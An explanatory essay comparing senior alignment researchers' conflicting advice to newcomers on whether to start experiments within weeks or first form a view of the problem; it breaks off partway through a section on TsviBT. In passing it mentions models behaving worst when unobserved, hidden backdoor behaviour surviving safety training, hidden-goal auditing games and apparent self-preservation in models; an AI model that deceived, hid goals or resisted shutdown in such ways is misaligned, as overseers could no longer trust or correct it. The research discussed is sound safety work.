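# Senior alignment researchers' conflicting advice on committing to a research agenda early

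## The choice a newcomer faces and the people who give advice on it

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems, especially future systems more capable than people, to do what humans want. The main worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of important tasks. Richard Ngo (2022) argued in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* that realistic training methods could plausibly produce a misaligned AGI, one with goals that people would find very undesirable, and that it would use its intelligence to pursue them.

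Most machine learning researchers try to raise a model's average performance. Alignment researchers, as Ngo wrote in *Defining alignment research* (2024), care mainly about a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare and occur mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Researchers can't simply count such failures with a standard test, which is one reason people in the field disagree about what progress would look like.

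Senior researchers also disagree about how to enter the field. Some tell newcomers to begin concrete work in one area within weeks. Others tell them to understand the whole problem and the competing answers to it before they build a career on any one approach.

### What a research agenda is

A newcomer who commits to a research agenda is choosing a line of work with its own account of the alignment problem, its own methods, and a reason to expect those methods to help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of a yearly catalogue of the field, sorts a year of work into about 70 agendas, though the boundaries between them are blurry. The review's *Methodology* acknowledges that an agenda may be united by shared methods, shared aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are tightly coordinated, like the Circuits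 work at the AI company Anthropic, which tries to trace the computations inside neural networks. Others have no leader. The largest of these is the routine work of nudging models towards better outputs, which occupies more than 500 people at the big companies by the compilers' rough estimate.

Two agendas show how much more than method can differ.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks' internals to learn how they compute their outputs. Researchers study the internals because a model's answers can look fine even when the computation behind them is not. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that detects whether a concept is present in the network's internal activity, or steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to that activity and observing how its behaviour changes. Experiments like these can take minutes on a small model. Researchers hope they will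 lead to tools for catching deception or hidden goals in real systems. The Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers the branch that aims directly at building such tools, and estimates that it has 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

Theorists of agency, such as the independent researcher John Wentworth, think that nobody yet has the right concepts for agency, which here means having goals and acting on a picture of the world to reach them. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, explains his current work with the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any small uncertainty about their velocities, so detailed knowledge of the starting state soon becomes worthless. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, still help to predict anything. Anyone who wants to predict the gas, whether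 a human, an alien or a superintelligence, therefore ends up with the concept of energy. Wentworth calls such a concept a natural abstraction. If the things people care about are natural in the same way, an AI should have concepts for them too, and researchers could find those concepts inside the system and point its planning at them. One commenter on the post objected that love and humour may be natural only to minds built like ours. The Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the agenda.

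Both agendas include interpretability. Wentworth wants it too, but only after theory has cleared up the confusions about agency and abstraction, because he thinks trial and error works well in engineering mostly where solid theory has already narrowed the search. If he's right, many of today's interpretability experiments may not carry over to the AIs that matter most. If he's wrong, researchers who wait for the theory will lack useful tools in the meantime. So a newcomer who picks interpretability experiments because she likes coding has also, possibly without noticing, taken a side on whether the field understands its subject well enough to proceed by experiment.

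Agendas also differ in the problems they try to solve. The Shallow Review matches each agenda to a list of core problems drawn up by the researcher davidad. Its *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that bear on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people shut it down or change it. The review warns that the list reflects one view of the field.

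### The advisers and their readers

Five researchers and one training program supply most of the advice at issue.

- Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. MATS's profile *Neel Nanda* credits him with about 50 alumni of its program. He writes for people who want to teach themselves interpretability and reach a first project.
- Richard Ngo works on the case for expecting misalignment, and names "what's the best argument that AGI will be misaligned?" as the question that drew him in. Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, writes mainly for students and people early in their careers who already think AGI safety is where they can do the most good.
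- John Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018, got his first research grant about a year later, and sets his own agenda. Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, addresses people with a broad technical background, probably at graduate level, who like the idea of charting their own course.
- TsviBT, a writer on the theory of minds and alignment, spent about a decade on what he regards as the hard part of the problem. TsviBT (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, sends away anyone who is mainly looking for a job, and doesn't particularly recommend that the rest try either.
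- Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, runs fast experiments on language models. He worked on the "sleeper agents" paper, which found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model. His advice comes from an interview, Perez, in *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), and its closing appeal is to junior researchers who spend months reading.
- MATS is a nonprofit that places newcomers with experienced mentors for a 12-week research fellowship, with a possible extension. MATS says that it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. The summer 2026 round, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

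Most of this advice appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, and most of it draws on personal experience. The advisers are fairly open about that. TsviBT says he wrote his post in a day, without evidence or justification, and doesn't know whether his mentoring succeeded. Wentworth guesses that someone with his 2018 background could get a first grant in a few months. Perez added under his own interview that people who don't like his research shouldn't listen to him on choosing projects. None of the five compares newcomers who took one route with similar newcomers who took the other. All five also had some success with their own routes, and people who tried the same routes and gave up don't write this kind of advice.

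Some of the conflict may arise because the advice is meant for different readers. A student with no research experience and a physicist with ten years of it could reasonably get opposite instructions. But that can't explain all of it. A recent graduate who is strong in mathematics, can code and wants to work on whatever matters most roughly fits the reader that Ngo, Wentworth and TsviBT each describe, and they would still give her different advice.

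### Four decisions inside one question

"Should I commit early?" sounds like a single question, and much of the advice answers it as one. It contains at least four decisions:

- When to start doing research, meaning when to run an experiment or attempt a proof, however small, instead of only reading and taking courses.
- How many agendas to compare first. Reading and comparing several agendas before choosing one to work on is a survey. It can take a weekend or a year.
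- Whose agenda to join. A newcomer can enter an apprenticeship, learning research by working on an experienced researcher's agenda under that person's guidance, or can try to set an agenda of her own.
- How long to stay.

Suppose a physics graduate called Ines decides on a Monday to try alignment research. By Friday she has trained a probe on a small language model. The next week she tests whether a model answers differently when the prompt looks like an exam. In the evenings she reads Wentworth's posts and the objections to them. Four months later she joins a 12-week fellowship under a mentor who works on a different topic, and when it ends she leaves to study theory. Ines started at once, but in her first half-year or so she never committed to anything for more than 12 weeks. She could also have started late and committed for much longer, by reading for a year and then entering a five-year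 doctorate on the first agenda where she was offered a place.

The advisers sometimes treat starting on a narrow topic and staying with it as separate decisions. Perez mentions people who worked with him, came to disagree with his way of doing research and went off in other directions, and he thinks this helped them form their own opinions. In the AI governance section of his post, Ngo tells newcomers to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it, but adds that they needn't stick with it.

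Still, apprentices usually begin with deference, which means adopting another person's conclusion without checking the reasons for it. The mentor proposes the question, and the apprentice also takes on the mentor's view of why it matters. TsviBT accepts that some deference is unavoidable but warns that people often go for years without examining such background assumptions, by which time their whole working life depends on them. If he is right, a 12-week project can turn into a ten-year commitment that nobody decided on. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

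Agendas also change while people are working on them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and towards solving safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Somebody who joined either team in 2023 to reverse-engineer networks could have ended up on a different agenda without changing jobs. Researchers still disagree about how much of a network people can understand. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks most neurons are readable, and that Nanda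 disputes this.

Two beliefs affect all four decisions. The first is about how settled the field is. A field is pre-paradigmatic when its researchers do not yet agree on the problems, the methods or what counts as progress. Wentworth borrows an example from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Before Newton, everyone who wrote on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and argued with rival schools as much as they studied nature. TsviBT uses "pre-paradigm" for something stronger, that no one is remotely close to knowing how to go about finding a solution. Wentworth's description can be true without TsviBT's, since researchers may disagree while one of them is on the right track. A newcomer who accepts only Wentworth's description therefore has more reason to expect that some existing agenda is worth joining than one who also accepts TsviBT's.

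The other belief is about timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most research or poses extreme risks. Arb Research collected what leaders of the largest AI companies had said about when AI would fully automate AI research and development. Their answers included mid-2027, March 2028 and a range from 2028 to 2035. For someone starting in December 2026, the earliest date leaves roughly half a year, about the length of two MATS fellowships, while the latest leaves eight or nine years, enough for a long survey and then a doctorate.

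## The advice to start research in one area within weeks

Nanda gives the most specific timetable of the five researchers. In his guide to mechanistic interpretability, last updated in September 2025, he asks newcomers to know basic Python and some introductory machine learning. He then advises them to prepare for at most a month before starting research, which he expects them to do badly at first. He thinks interpretability suits this approach unusually well because there is plenty of teaching material, the experiments don't need much computing power, and results come back quickly.

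### A month of basics, then throwaway projects

Nanda means a full-time month, around 200 hours, and he lets part-timers take longer. Newcomers spend much of that time writing code. They build from scratch a simple transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They also brush up on linear algebra, the only branch of mathematics he marks as essential, and learn a few standard techniques well enough to use them on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. One technique is activation patching, which involves copying part of the network's internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the output changes, to see if that part mattered.

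One of his exercises shows the level he has in mind. The newcomer gets a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and runs both sets through GPT-2 Small. She averages the activity in a middle layer over each set and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. If all goes well, the difference is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to happiness. She then adds a multiple of it to the layer's activity while GPT-2 Small is writing, and has another model rate how happy the text seems. The size of the multiple matters a lot, so she has to try several.

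Reading is a small part of this month. Nanda wants her to skim widely and to read at least one paper carefully from start to finish. He warns academics against spending months on papers before writing any code. He doesn't expect anyone to feel ready when the month ends, so she moves on anyway and fills gaps in her knowledge as she finds them during a project.

The next stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Nanda suggests repeating a published result and then extending it a little. One paper on his list found that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses a request. Checking this on a different model is easy because the newcomer can reuse the data, while trying the method on a new concept is harder. She can also take a model trained to keep a word secret and try every technique she knows to extract it.

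At this stage, Nanda doesn't care much whether the ideas are good or whether anyone writes them up. He wants a new researcher to practice exploring and testing hunches. If she has learned nothing after two hours of exploring, she should change her approach, and after two or three dead ends she can pick another problem. To test a hunch, she should start by spending five minutes listing the ways it could be false. After every project, she should spend at least an hour going over what went wrong. Two to four weeks is enough time for anything from two long projects to twenty one-day ones.

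After that she works in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each, she reviews the project and switches to a new one unless the current one looks really promising. She starts coming up with her own ideas, checking whether others have tried them, and writing up what worked. A project that passes several reviews becomes a longer one.

Someone who followed all this full-time would reach her first sprint after six to eight weeks. By the end of six months she could have finished between nine and twenty sprints. So although she commits to an area on the first day, she never goes more than two weeks on a question without having to justify it again. (Nanda also warns against the opposite habit of hopping between ideas so fast that she never learns to get unstuck.)

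### Fast skills first, taste later

The timetable follows from a claim about how people learn. A feedback loop is the time between making a research decision and learning whether it was a good one, and Nanda sorts research skills by its length:

- Minutes to hours: writing and debugging experiments, and interpreting a single result.
- Days: understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results.
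- Weeks: choosing the next experiment, knowing when to drop a project, spotting a bad idea without having to try it.
- Months: coming up with good ideas.

People learn by trying things and seeing the results, so they learn fastest when results come quickly. A beginner who runs an experiment every ten minutes would get about 1,200 results in a 200-hour month. If she spends that month on an original idea that takes half a year to test, she will have learned nothing yet about whether the idea was good.

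Nanda therefore tells beginners not to worry yet about research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Until they have some, they should "cheat" by extending an existing paper or taking a problem from a mentor. He adds that novices often become confident in a direction well before they learn to distrust bad ideas. This doesn't trouble him much, because finding out that they were wrong is a good lesson, and they lose little time if the project lasts three days.

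A mentor can also help a newcomer acquire taste faster. Nanda suggests that before a meeting, the newcomer should write down her questions and predict the mentor's answers. She should also score each of her project ideas out of ten before looking at the mentor's scores, and then ask about the big differences. If she has no mentor, she can read only a paper's introduction and then guess what the researchers did and found.

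These exercises shorten a feedback loop from months to a few days or less, which is a real gain. But when her score matches the mentor's, she learns only that they agree, and the idea may still be poor. The exercises are a quick way to acquire good taste from a mentor who has it, but if the mentor's taste is bad, she picks up the mentor's mistakes too and will have trouble noticing them. Nanda says that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have bad taste, but he leaves readers to decide what to do about that.

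Some evidence for the timetable comes from Nanda's report that people who were totally new to interpretability have often published a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his MATS stream. He had selected them from the applicants, and they met a mentor every week. Their success shows that a beginner can become productive very quickly under those conditions, but not how someone working alone would do, or whether the same people would have done better after a month spent comparing agendas. Nanda doesn't claim otherwise. He explains in a footnote that by "mistake" he means something he often sees people do and thinks serves them badly.

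AI tools complicate the argument a bit. Nanda tells newcomers to use language models for nearly everything, and he credits better models with a good part of the improvement he saw in his fellows over six months. If the tools take over more of the experiment code, everyone can easily acquire the skills that are quick to learn, and judgement about what to work on becomes what researchers lack most. That might be a reason to learn judgement first, but the same tools also let a beginner finish more projects in a month, and Nanda thinks people develop judgement by finishing projects.

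### What Nanda told a reader who hadn't chosen yet

A recent graduate who was about to start working on AI safety alone noticed that the timetable begins after the biggest decision, choosing an agenda. In a comment under the guide, the graduate asked whether someone who already has a decent grasp of the alignment problem should spend hours, days or weeks on that choice before learning the basics of one agenda.

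Nanda said he was a big fan of exploring, but that one of the best ways to explore is to try learning some of the basics. Many applicants to his MATS stream have never done interpretability, and they spend a weekend on a small project. He expects them to learn more from that weekend about whether they want to do this work than they would from a lot of reading and thinking.

But he said trying things "is not as helpful" for someone whose priority is thinking hard about theories of change (accounts of how a line of work would make AI safer) rather than personal fit. He also thought it pretty valuable to understand the key recent papers in each subfield. He worried about people who spend all their time looking for the optimal thing to do and forget that at some point they have to do something.

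The graduate recognised the pattern. Each new article had made them doubt their previous plan, so they had done less work and learned less than if they had just tried something.

So Nanda does endorse a short survey, but he never says how many papers or weeks it should take. A newcomer could also use his weekend test on four different agendas and know a fair amount about where she fits after a month. The comparison would favor empirical work, though, because a weekend is long enough to train a probe and get a result, while a weekend of theory might produce only confusion, even for someone who would be good at it after a year.

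Nanda wants breadth within interpretability as well. He tells people to study a model's visible behaviour when that is enough, and to watch out for passing fads. In the careers part of the guide, he tells readers motivated by safety to look at other areas too, including evaluations, AI control (keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check). He thinks the last two are neglected compared with interpretability. But the timetable doesn't set aside a week for looking at these other areas.

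### Ngo's version: the mentor comes first

Ngo also wants people to start quickly, but he cares more about whom they start with. In *AGI safety career advice*, he says the main priority for someone with little research experience is to find the best mentor possible, for instance in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. The mentor needn't work on alignment, since most of the best mentors didn't, at least in 2023. But because a PhD takes years, he says students should make sure their supervisor would be excited to supervise work relevant to alignment.

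A newcomer who follows Nanda's advice commits to an area and may have no mentor for a while, though he tells her to make finding one a priority. If she follows Ngo's advice, she commits to a mentor instead and learns how to do research, perhaps before she has an alignment agenda. She still has those skills if she later decides that the mentor's topic doesn't matter much for AI safety.

Ngo argues for starting quickly partly because deep learning has much shallower foundations than physics or mathematics. He says people from those fields expect to have to master deep foundations before they can contribute, but first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin deep learning, and coding matters more. He thinks people can also learn many of the ideas behind alignment along the way. For most people who have already chosen this career and aren't machine learning researchers, he prioritizes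 practicing experiments over taking an introductory alignment course, although he wants everyone to know the course's ideas eventually.

Ngo is much harder on junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research". He says they should assume that it's useless until it leads to code or a proof, and that they will have to write the code or proof themselves. The main exception is threat modelling, working out how AI could lead to catastrophe, though he finds most of that work too vague. Senior researchers with intuitions from years of experiments may be able to step back and think at a high level, but junior researchers can't plan on doing the same. Ngo's own best-known work is threat modelling, so he is warning most newcomers away from work close to his own.

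A newcomer still has to ask whether a direction makes sense. Ngo expects most projects, and most research directions, to fail. He tells people to look hard for the core intuitions behind a direction, because impressive mathematics or a complicated algorithm can hide their absence. He calls this a type of conceptual research, done to steer one's own work and not for publication. So the thinking happens alongside the experiments, though he doesn't say how much time it should take.

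He similarly advises newcomers to AI governance to pick one topic, which they don't have to keep. He lists about two dozen, such as detecting data centres and keeping tamper-evident logs on AI chips, and wishes each had a world expert on applying it to AGI. He suggests that newcomers write about their topic as they learn, and thinks they could plausibly produce something that advances the frontier within six months. They will then branch into neighbouring topics, and will handle broad questions of strategy much better once they have detailed knowledge to reason from. Six months seems plausible mainly because so few people were working on these topics when he wrote. Reaching the frontier will take longer on topics that others have since taken up.

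### Others who tell newcomers to begin

Akash and colleagues (2022), in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, warn newcomers against trying to catch up on the literature before contributing ideas. Nanda wants people to stop reading because experiments teach more, whereas Akash and colleagues want newcomers to write down naive hypotheses before reading makes other people's ways of framing the problem hard to ignore. They also think that years of mathematics courses are unnecessary, and that someone can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year.

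But they also describe two traps that involve committing too soon. One is starting a project, often of three months or more, without a clear idea of how it reduces the risk. The other is taking on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding why it would help with alignment as a whole. To avoid that, they tell newcomers to try to solve the entire problem: propose a solution, break it, patch it, and repeat. The solutions probably won't be good, but the newcomer learns which obstacles keep coming back. So a newcomer could follow their advice to start in the first week without having joined anyone's agenda by the third month.

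They admit that people can overcorrect for any of the seven traps. A commenter went further and questioned the standard of success, noting that many researchers who made important contributions have PhDs and that nobody is close to solving alignment. Six months may be enough to engage with the existing research, but that doesn't help much if the research is on the wrong track.

Pauliina (2025) was still trying to enter AI safety when writing *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, having begun a full-time move into the field in March 2025 and spent most of the first seven months applying for jobs and fellowships. Pauliina concluded that applicants end up practising how to look competent, and advises people to stop applying if they have short timelines, keep getting rejected, can motivate themselves and have enough money to manage without a salary. Pauliina recommends that they choose the risk they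 would most like to reduce and the one to three interventions most likely to reduce it, then find out who is already working on those interventions and offer them specific help for free.

The first step is a survey, although the title suggests skipping it. In a comment, Pauliina described spending about the first two months mainly reading before settling on an international agreement on red lines as the best intervention. A forum user called plex, who encouraged the post, added a footnote against deference. plex would rather work with someone who has practised figuring out what's good than with someone looking for a role that another person has judged worth funding.

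Commenters found the first step the hardest. One had spent a long time calculating which scenario and interventions to pick, then noticed that failing to specialise was doing more harm than a wrong choice would. That commenter suggested listing five candidates and throwing dice. Another pointed out that someone without contacts or credentials can't just start working on lobbying or policy, and could do real damage there. Pauliina answered that the work could be very small and low-risk, such as spotting mistakes on an organisation's website and offering to fix them. This makes the advice safer, but work that small may teach a newcomer very little about research.

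A career adviser at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers with a large social impact, has spoken with hundreds of people who wanted to work on AI risk. The adviser recommends starting with a couple of dozen hours of basic reading and listening. By then a newcomer should be able to hold a half-hour conversation about the core problems and a few possible solutions, and should have loosely held opinions about how fast AI will progress and which organisations' plans make sense. The adviser then suggests small tests that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as writing a blog post about a think tank's report, and says most people should widen their range of options before narrowing it.

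Two dozen hours is about an eighth of Nanda's 200-hour month. At the half an hour a day the adviser suggests for busy people, the survey would take about seven weeks, but someone working full-time could finish it in less than one. A survey that short would hardly delay the start of research, and the graduate who asked Nanda about hours, days or weeks could have finished it and begun coding in the same week. This doesn't settle whether two dozen hours is enough to judge an agenda.

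The adviser thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can make the switch within three months, and reports that almost everyone on those calls who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. The adviser doesn't say how many others followed them without finding work.

Newcomers were still hearing much the same advice in autumn 2026. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) records conversations held mainly at EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference, that September. Someone called Florian summarized the advice as "Do things. Ideally with other people." The reason given is that newcomers need to update their views as fast as possible, and they need some views to start from.

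That second point improves on the plain instruction to start. If a newcomer believes that probes will detect lying models, and her probe then fails on a slightly different set of questions, she has learned something about the agenda. If she had trained the same probe with no opinion either way, she might only have learned how to train probes. Madeleine L treats all the advice in the notes as possibilities to test, which is sensible because most of it comes from conversations at one event.

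### Can a project show that an agenda matters?

A newcomer can learn from a short project whether she likes the work and is any good at it, but not whether the work will make advanced AI safer. Nanda partly concedes this objection to the advice.

By the end of her first week, Ines, the physics graduate who trained a probe on a small language model, knows that she enjoys debugging and that her probe separates true statements from false ones most of the time. She doesn't know whether a probe would still work on a far more capable model with a reason to hide what it's thinking, because that depends on systems that don't exist yet. She may wait years for an answer, and it may come too late to be useful. Nanda's argument that people should learn first where feedback is fast doesn't help her here, because it isn't about which agenda to choose.

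An exchange under *AGI safety career advice* shows that experiments sometimes settle little. Ngo had recommended work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. A commenter replied that a newcomer would gain most by thinking about debate for a while, working out which assumptions it needs, noticing that making them hold is the hard part, and then working on that. Ngo answered that he counts anything as a solution if it aligns an AGI that can in turn solve alignment for its successor: "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda." They disagree about how far the method has to scale and whether anyone could tell in advance when it will break, and Ines might not find out who is right even after a year of weekend debate experiments.

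Another commenter on Ngo's post, who had quit a job and studied for six months before doing independent research, expected people without mentors to drift towards areas where small experiments give quick answers, above all interpretability. That would be a sensible choice for each of them, but if many newcomers followed the same advice, fewer people would work on questions that are hard to test, whether or not those questions matter more.

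One reply is that fit matters more than the agenda. Ngo thinks that, for most pairs of AGI safety jobs, the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighs the other differences in impact. If so, a weekend project tests what matters most. But this is hard to reconcile with his view that most research directions fail, since somebody perfectly suited to a failing direction won't achieve much. He could answer that nobody can tell in advance which directions will succeed, so fit is the one big difference a newcomer can measure. That seems right for directions that look equally promising, but it gives her no reason to ignore a clear gap in the argument for a particular direction.

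Another reply is to divide the labour. One contributor to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thinks it's fine, maybe even great, for many people not to worry about theories of change at all, but is concerned about some work that lacks a clear argument for its eventual usefulness. A research team can certainly work this way, with a few people choosing the direction and the rest following it. But a newcomer who leaves that choice to others still has to decide whom to defer to.

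The best reply, I think, would grant most of the objection and ask what the alternative is.

 

Reading can't settle the question either. Nanda, Ngo and Wentworth have all read a great deal and still disagree about which agendas are promising. A newcomer who picks the wrong area and leaves after two weeks loses little time, and much of what they learn about running experiments and doubting their results carries over to other empirical agendas, though less of it carries over to theory.

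A newcomer can also pick a project that tests an agenda's value. Nanda describes a contest in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, some with interpretability tools and some without. If the tools help, the teams that have them should win. Teams with the tools came first and third, and a team without them came second, so the result was ambiguous, but it was evidence about the agenda itself. In another project that Nanda supervised, on apparent self-preservation in advanced models, simple methods that never looked inside the model were enough, so anyone on that project learned that interpreting a model doesn't always require its internals.

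Nanda's turn away from reverse-engineering whole networks supports this reply, because it came largely from the research's findings. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the alternative as work on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety problem and can be tested on today's models. Some of the tools still in use after this change are ones a beginner encounters in the first month. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works.

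Still, tests like these are better at revealing that a method is weak than at confirming that it works. A newcomer has good reason to doubt a tool that can't beat a well-written prompt today, but one that does beat it may still fail against a much more capable model that is trying to deceive her. To judge how it will do there, she needs an argument about how such models will differ from current ones, which she has to get from reading, other people or her own thinking.

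The reply also holds only if she is willing to leave interpretability. Nanda's sprint reviews are for checking whether a project is going well, and a project can go well within an agenda that doesn't matter. Nothing in the timetable prompts her to consider whether she should still be in the field. After a year she may have a paper, a mentor and most of her professional friends there, which will make the question harder to ask than it was in the first week.

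## The advice to form one's own view of the problem before joining an agenda

Wentworth and TsviBT want a newcomer to ask whether a line of work would help at all while she can still easily drop it. Wentworth wants her to skim the field, settle on a strategy and defend it in public, whereas TsviBT wants her to read very little and spend much of her time inventing ways to align an AI and working out why they fail. Neither tells her to read first and work later, though people tend to hear their advice that way.

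### Wentworth's route: from a skim to a published strategy

Wentworth wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* for technically trained people who want to set their own research direction, though he doesn't insist on a PhD. He mentions that other people enter the field through a mentor or an organisation, but he doesn't cover those routes. One reviewer on LessWrong had sent the post to several people and thought it especially valuable for junior researchers. Another wanted to hear from someone who had started out by following it.

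The newcomer starts by at least skimming a list of existing agendas, then reads more about those closest to the direction she wants to take. She needs to know which strategies have already failed, so that she doesn't repeat them, and enough jargon to explain her ideas to others. Wentworth also recommends a talk and an essay on why alignment is hard. He warns that many people disagree with both, and wants her to know them well enough to disagree in an informed way.

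Wentworth also tells readers to forget whatever clever idea they arrived with and start from a blank slate, because arguments thought up after choosing a strategy don't improve it. But a reader who goes deeper only into agendas that resemble her own direction will spend most of her time on the ones she already liked. Ines, the physics graduate, would probably read a lot about natural abstractions, which Wentworth explains with a box of gas, and very little about AI control. To compare agendas fairly, she would have to read closely at least one that she expected to dislike, which Wentworth doesn't ask her to do.

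After the reading come what he calls the Hamming questions. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, took to eating lunch with the chemists there. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and after a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were working on things that didn't seem important, and had to find somebody else to eat with. Wentworth wants every newcomer to answer two questions of this kind:

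- What are the most important problems in alignment?
- How are you going to solve them?

He thinks newcomers' most common mistake is having no idea what is holding alignment back or how their work would change that.

Suppose Ines answers that the most important problem is telling whether a very capable model is hiding something, and that she'll work on it by testing whether probes keep working as models grow. This gives other people much more to argue with than if she had said only that she works on probes. They can ask what she would conclude if her probes worked on every model she could get access to, since the model she's worried about will be more capable than any of those. She may have a good reply, or she may change her plan.

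Wentworth put this advice even more strongly a year later. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), he called it probably the most important principle for marginal researchers, but said he expected most people who weren't already convinced to learn it the hard way, as he had. This complicates the advice to put the Hamming questions first. If people mostly learn this lesson by working on something that didn't matter, a newcomer may learn it sooner from several short projects than from a blog post. But she would need a project that works and then turns out to be useless, because a failed probe would teach her only about probes. Such a project would count as a success in Nanda's sprint reviews.

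Next, Wentworth tells her to use whatever she knows that others in the field don't. He got his own insights into agency from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He quotes the researcher Adam Shimi's observation that most people who try to go where no one has gone end up in the most obvious direction. An idea that needs only programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone reads is worth writing up, but somebody may well have had it already. Wentworth thinks it is very promising when an existing strategy looks obviously wrong to a newcomer for a reason that a typical LessWrong reader wouldn't see. But the strategy may also look obviously wrong to a newcomer because she has misunderstood it.

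One commenter asked what someone without any unusual knowledge should do. The answer was to do an exercise called the Alignment Game Tree early on, in which people propose solutions and look for ways they fail, and then to study whatever seems useful. Someone who does that should end up reasonably different from other researchers without trying, but should branch out if she finds herself studying only machine learning.

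Wentworth's last step is to publish the strategy, along with the intuitions that actually led to it and plenty of examples. He advises theorists to sketch a possible experiment and experimenters to sketch the theory behind their ideas. He recommends publishing partly because it helps newcomers get funding. He expected most of them to win a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety research, by pointing to public writing that showed they understood the problem. He guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers to the Hamming questions got paid, but he was writing in 2021, when he said the fund was short of good projects to support.

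Publishing can also get the newcomer criticism that she couldn't come up with herself. But experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, so Wentworth suggests writing to them for feedback.

Wentworth also tells people to start early, but on the problem as a whole rather than on a technique. He advises people with a broad technical background to "take a stab at the problem and see how it goes." He suggests that undergraduates apply for a grant to try a summer project, because the attempt will show them which tools are useful.

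One reader who wrote to Wentworth had just handed in their notice and had a bachelor's degree in AI and about three years of savings. They proposed spending eight weeks trying to solve AI safety, then writing up the results and applying for a grant. Wentworth thought eight weeks was on the short side and suggested 12 to 16. He also said that writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results. In 16 weeks, someone on Nanda's timetable would have finished the basics, the throwaway projects and at least four sprints.

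### Byrnes and others who came in differently

Steven Byrnes, who later won funding for full-time alignment research, described a much less ambitious start in a comment under Wentworth's post. He took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, hoping he might one day write helpful comments on other people's blog posts. His first project was a short talk explaining the field to beginners. He finds it a lot easier to study a topic in order to do something with it than for its own sake, and a talk was the obvious choice.

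Then he had some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He came up with different ones and blogged about them for about a year while working full-time and raising children. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected his application but told him what was missing. Somebody shared it with others, and a few months later a different funder offered him a grant.

Byrnes also narrowed Wentworth's claim about the most common mistake. He thinks someone applying for a full-time grant should have a model of what is holding alignment back, but someone just starting to dabble won't have one yet. Wentworth accepts that there are other ways into the field. In his post, he describes clear answers to the Hamming questions as nearly sufficient for funding rather than necessary, and he points readers to Byrnes's story. With Byrnes's correction, people should be able to answer the questions before they ask for a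 salary, but they can start a first project without answers.

Other commenters had doubts about working alone at all. One argued that intuitions take time to develop and supervision makes everything much easier, so a newcomer might do better with a good supervisor in another field if its methods seem useful. This is close to Ngo's advice to put the mentor first. The commenter also worried that people could spend too long on conceptual agendas and not get much done.

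But a supervised path can also go wrong slowly. A seventh-year PhD student warned others against ending up in the same position, with vague ambitions of working on alignment and a thesis that was highly unlikely to apply to it. The student advised treating only the first couple of years of a PhD as preparation, because after that the work becomes too narrow to help with much besides the thesis.

### TsviBT: read little, and notice where you already defer

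*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* has a very short reading list. TsviBT suggests Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment, including a list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, and perhaps Yudkowsky's early book-length work *Creating Friendly AI*. He suggests not reading much more, because the field hasn't solved its problems and, in his view, hasn't even stated them well or picked out the important ones. A newcomer who read everything written on alignment would still have to find the right questions herself.

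TsviBT's advice is nearly the opposite of the survey Wentworth recommends, in which the reader skims several agendas to learn what people have tried. Someone following TsviBT's advice would encounter many of those agendas only later, when choosing proposals from the literature to critique.

TsviBT assumes that every newcomer is already deferring to others on many important questions, usually without having decided to. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), also by TsviBT, describes some signs of this. A person may think of an idea as belonging to someone in particular, be unable to recall the arguments for it or think of anything that would change her mind, or feel nervous about saying the opposite.

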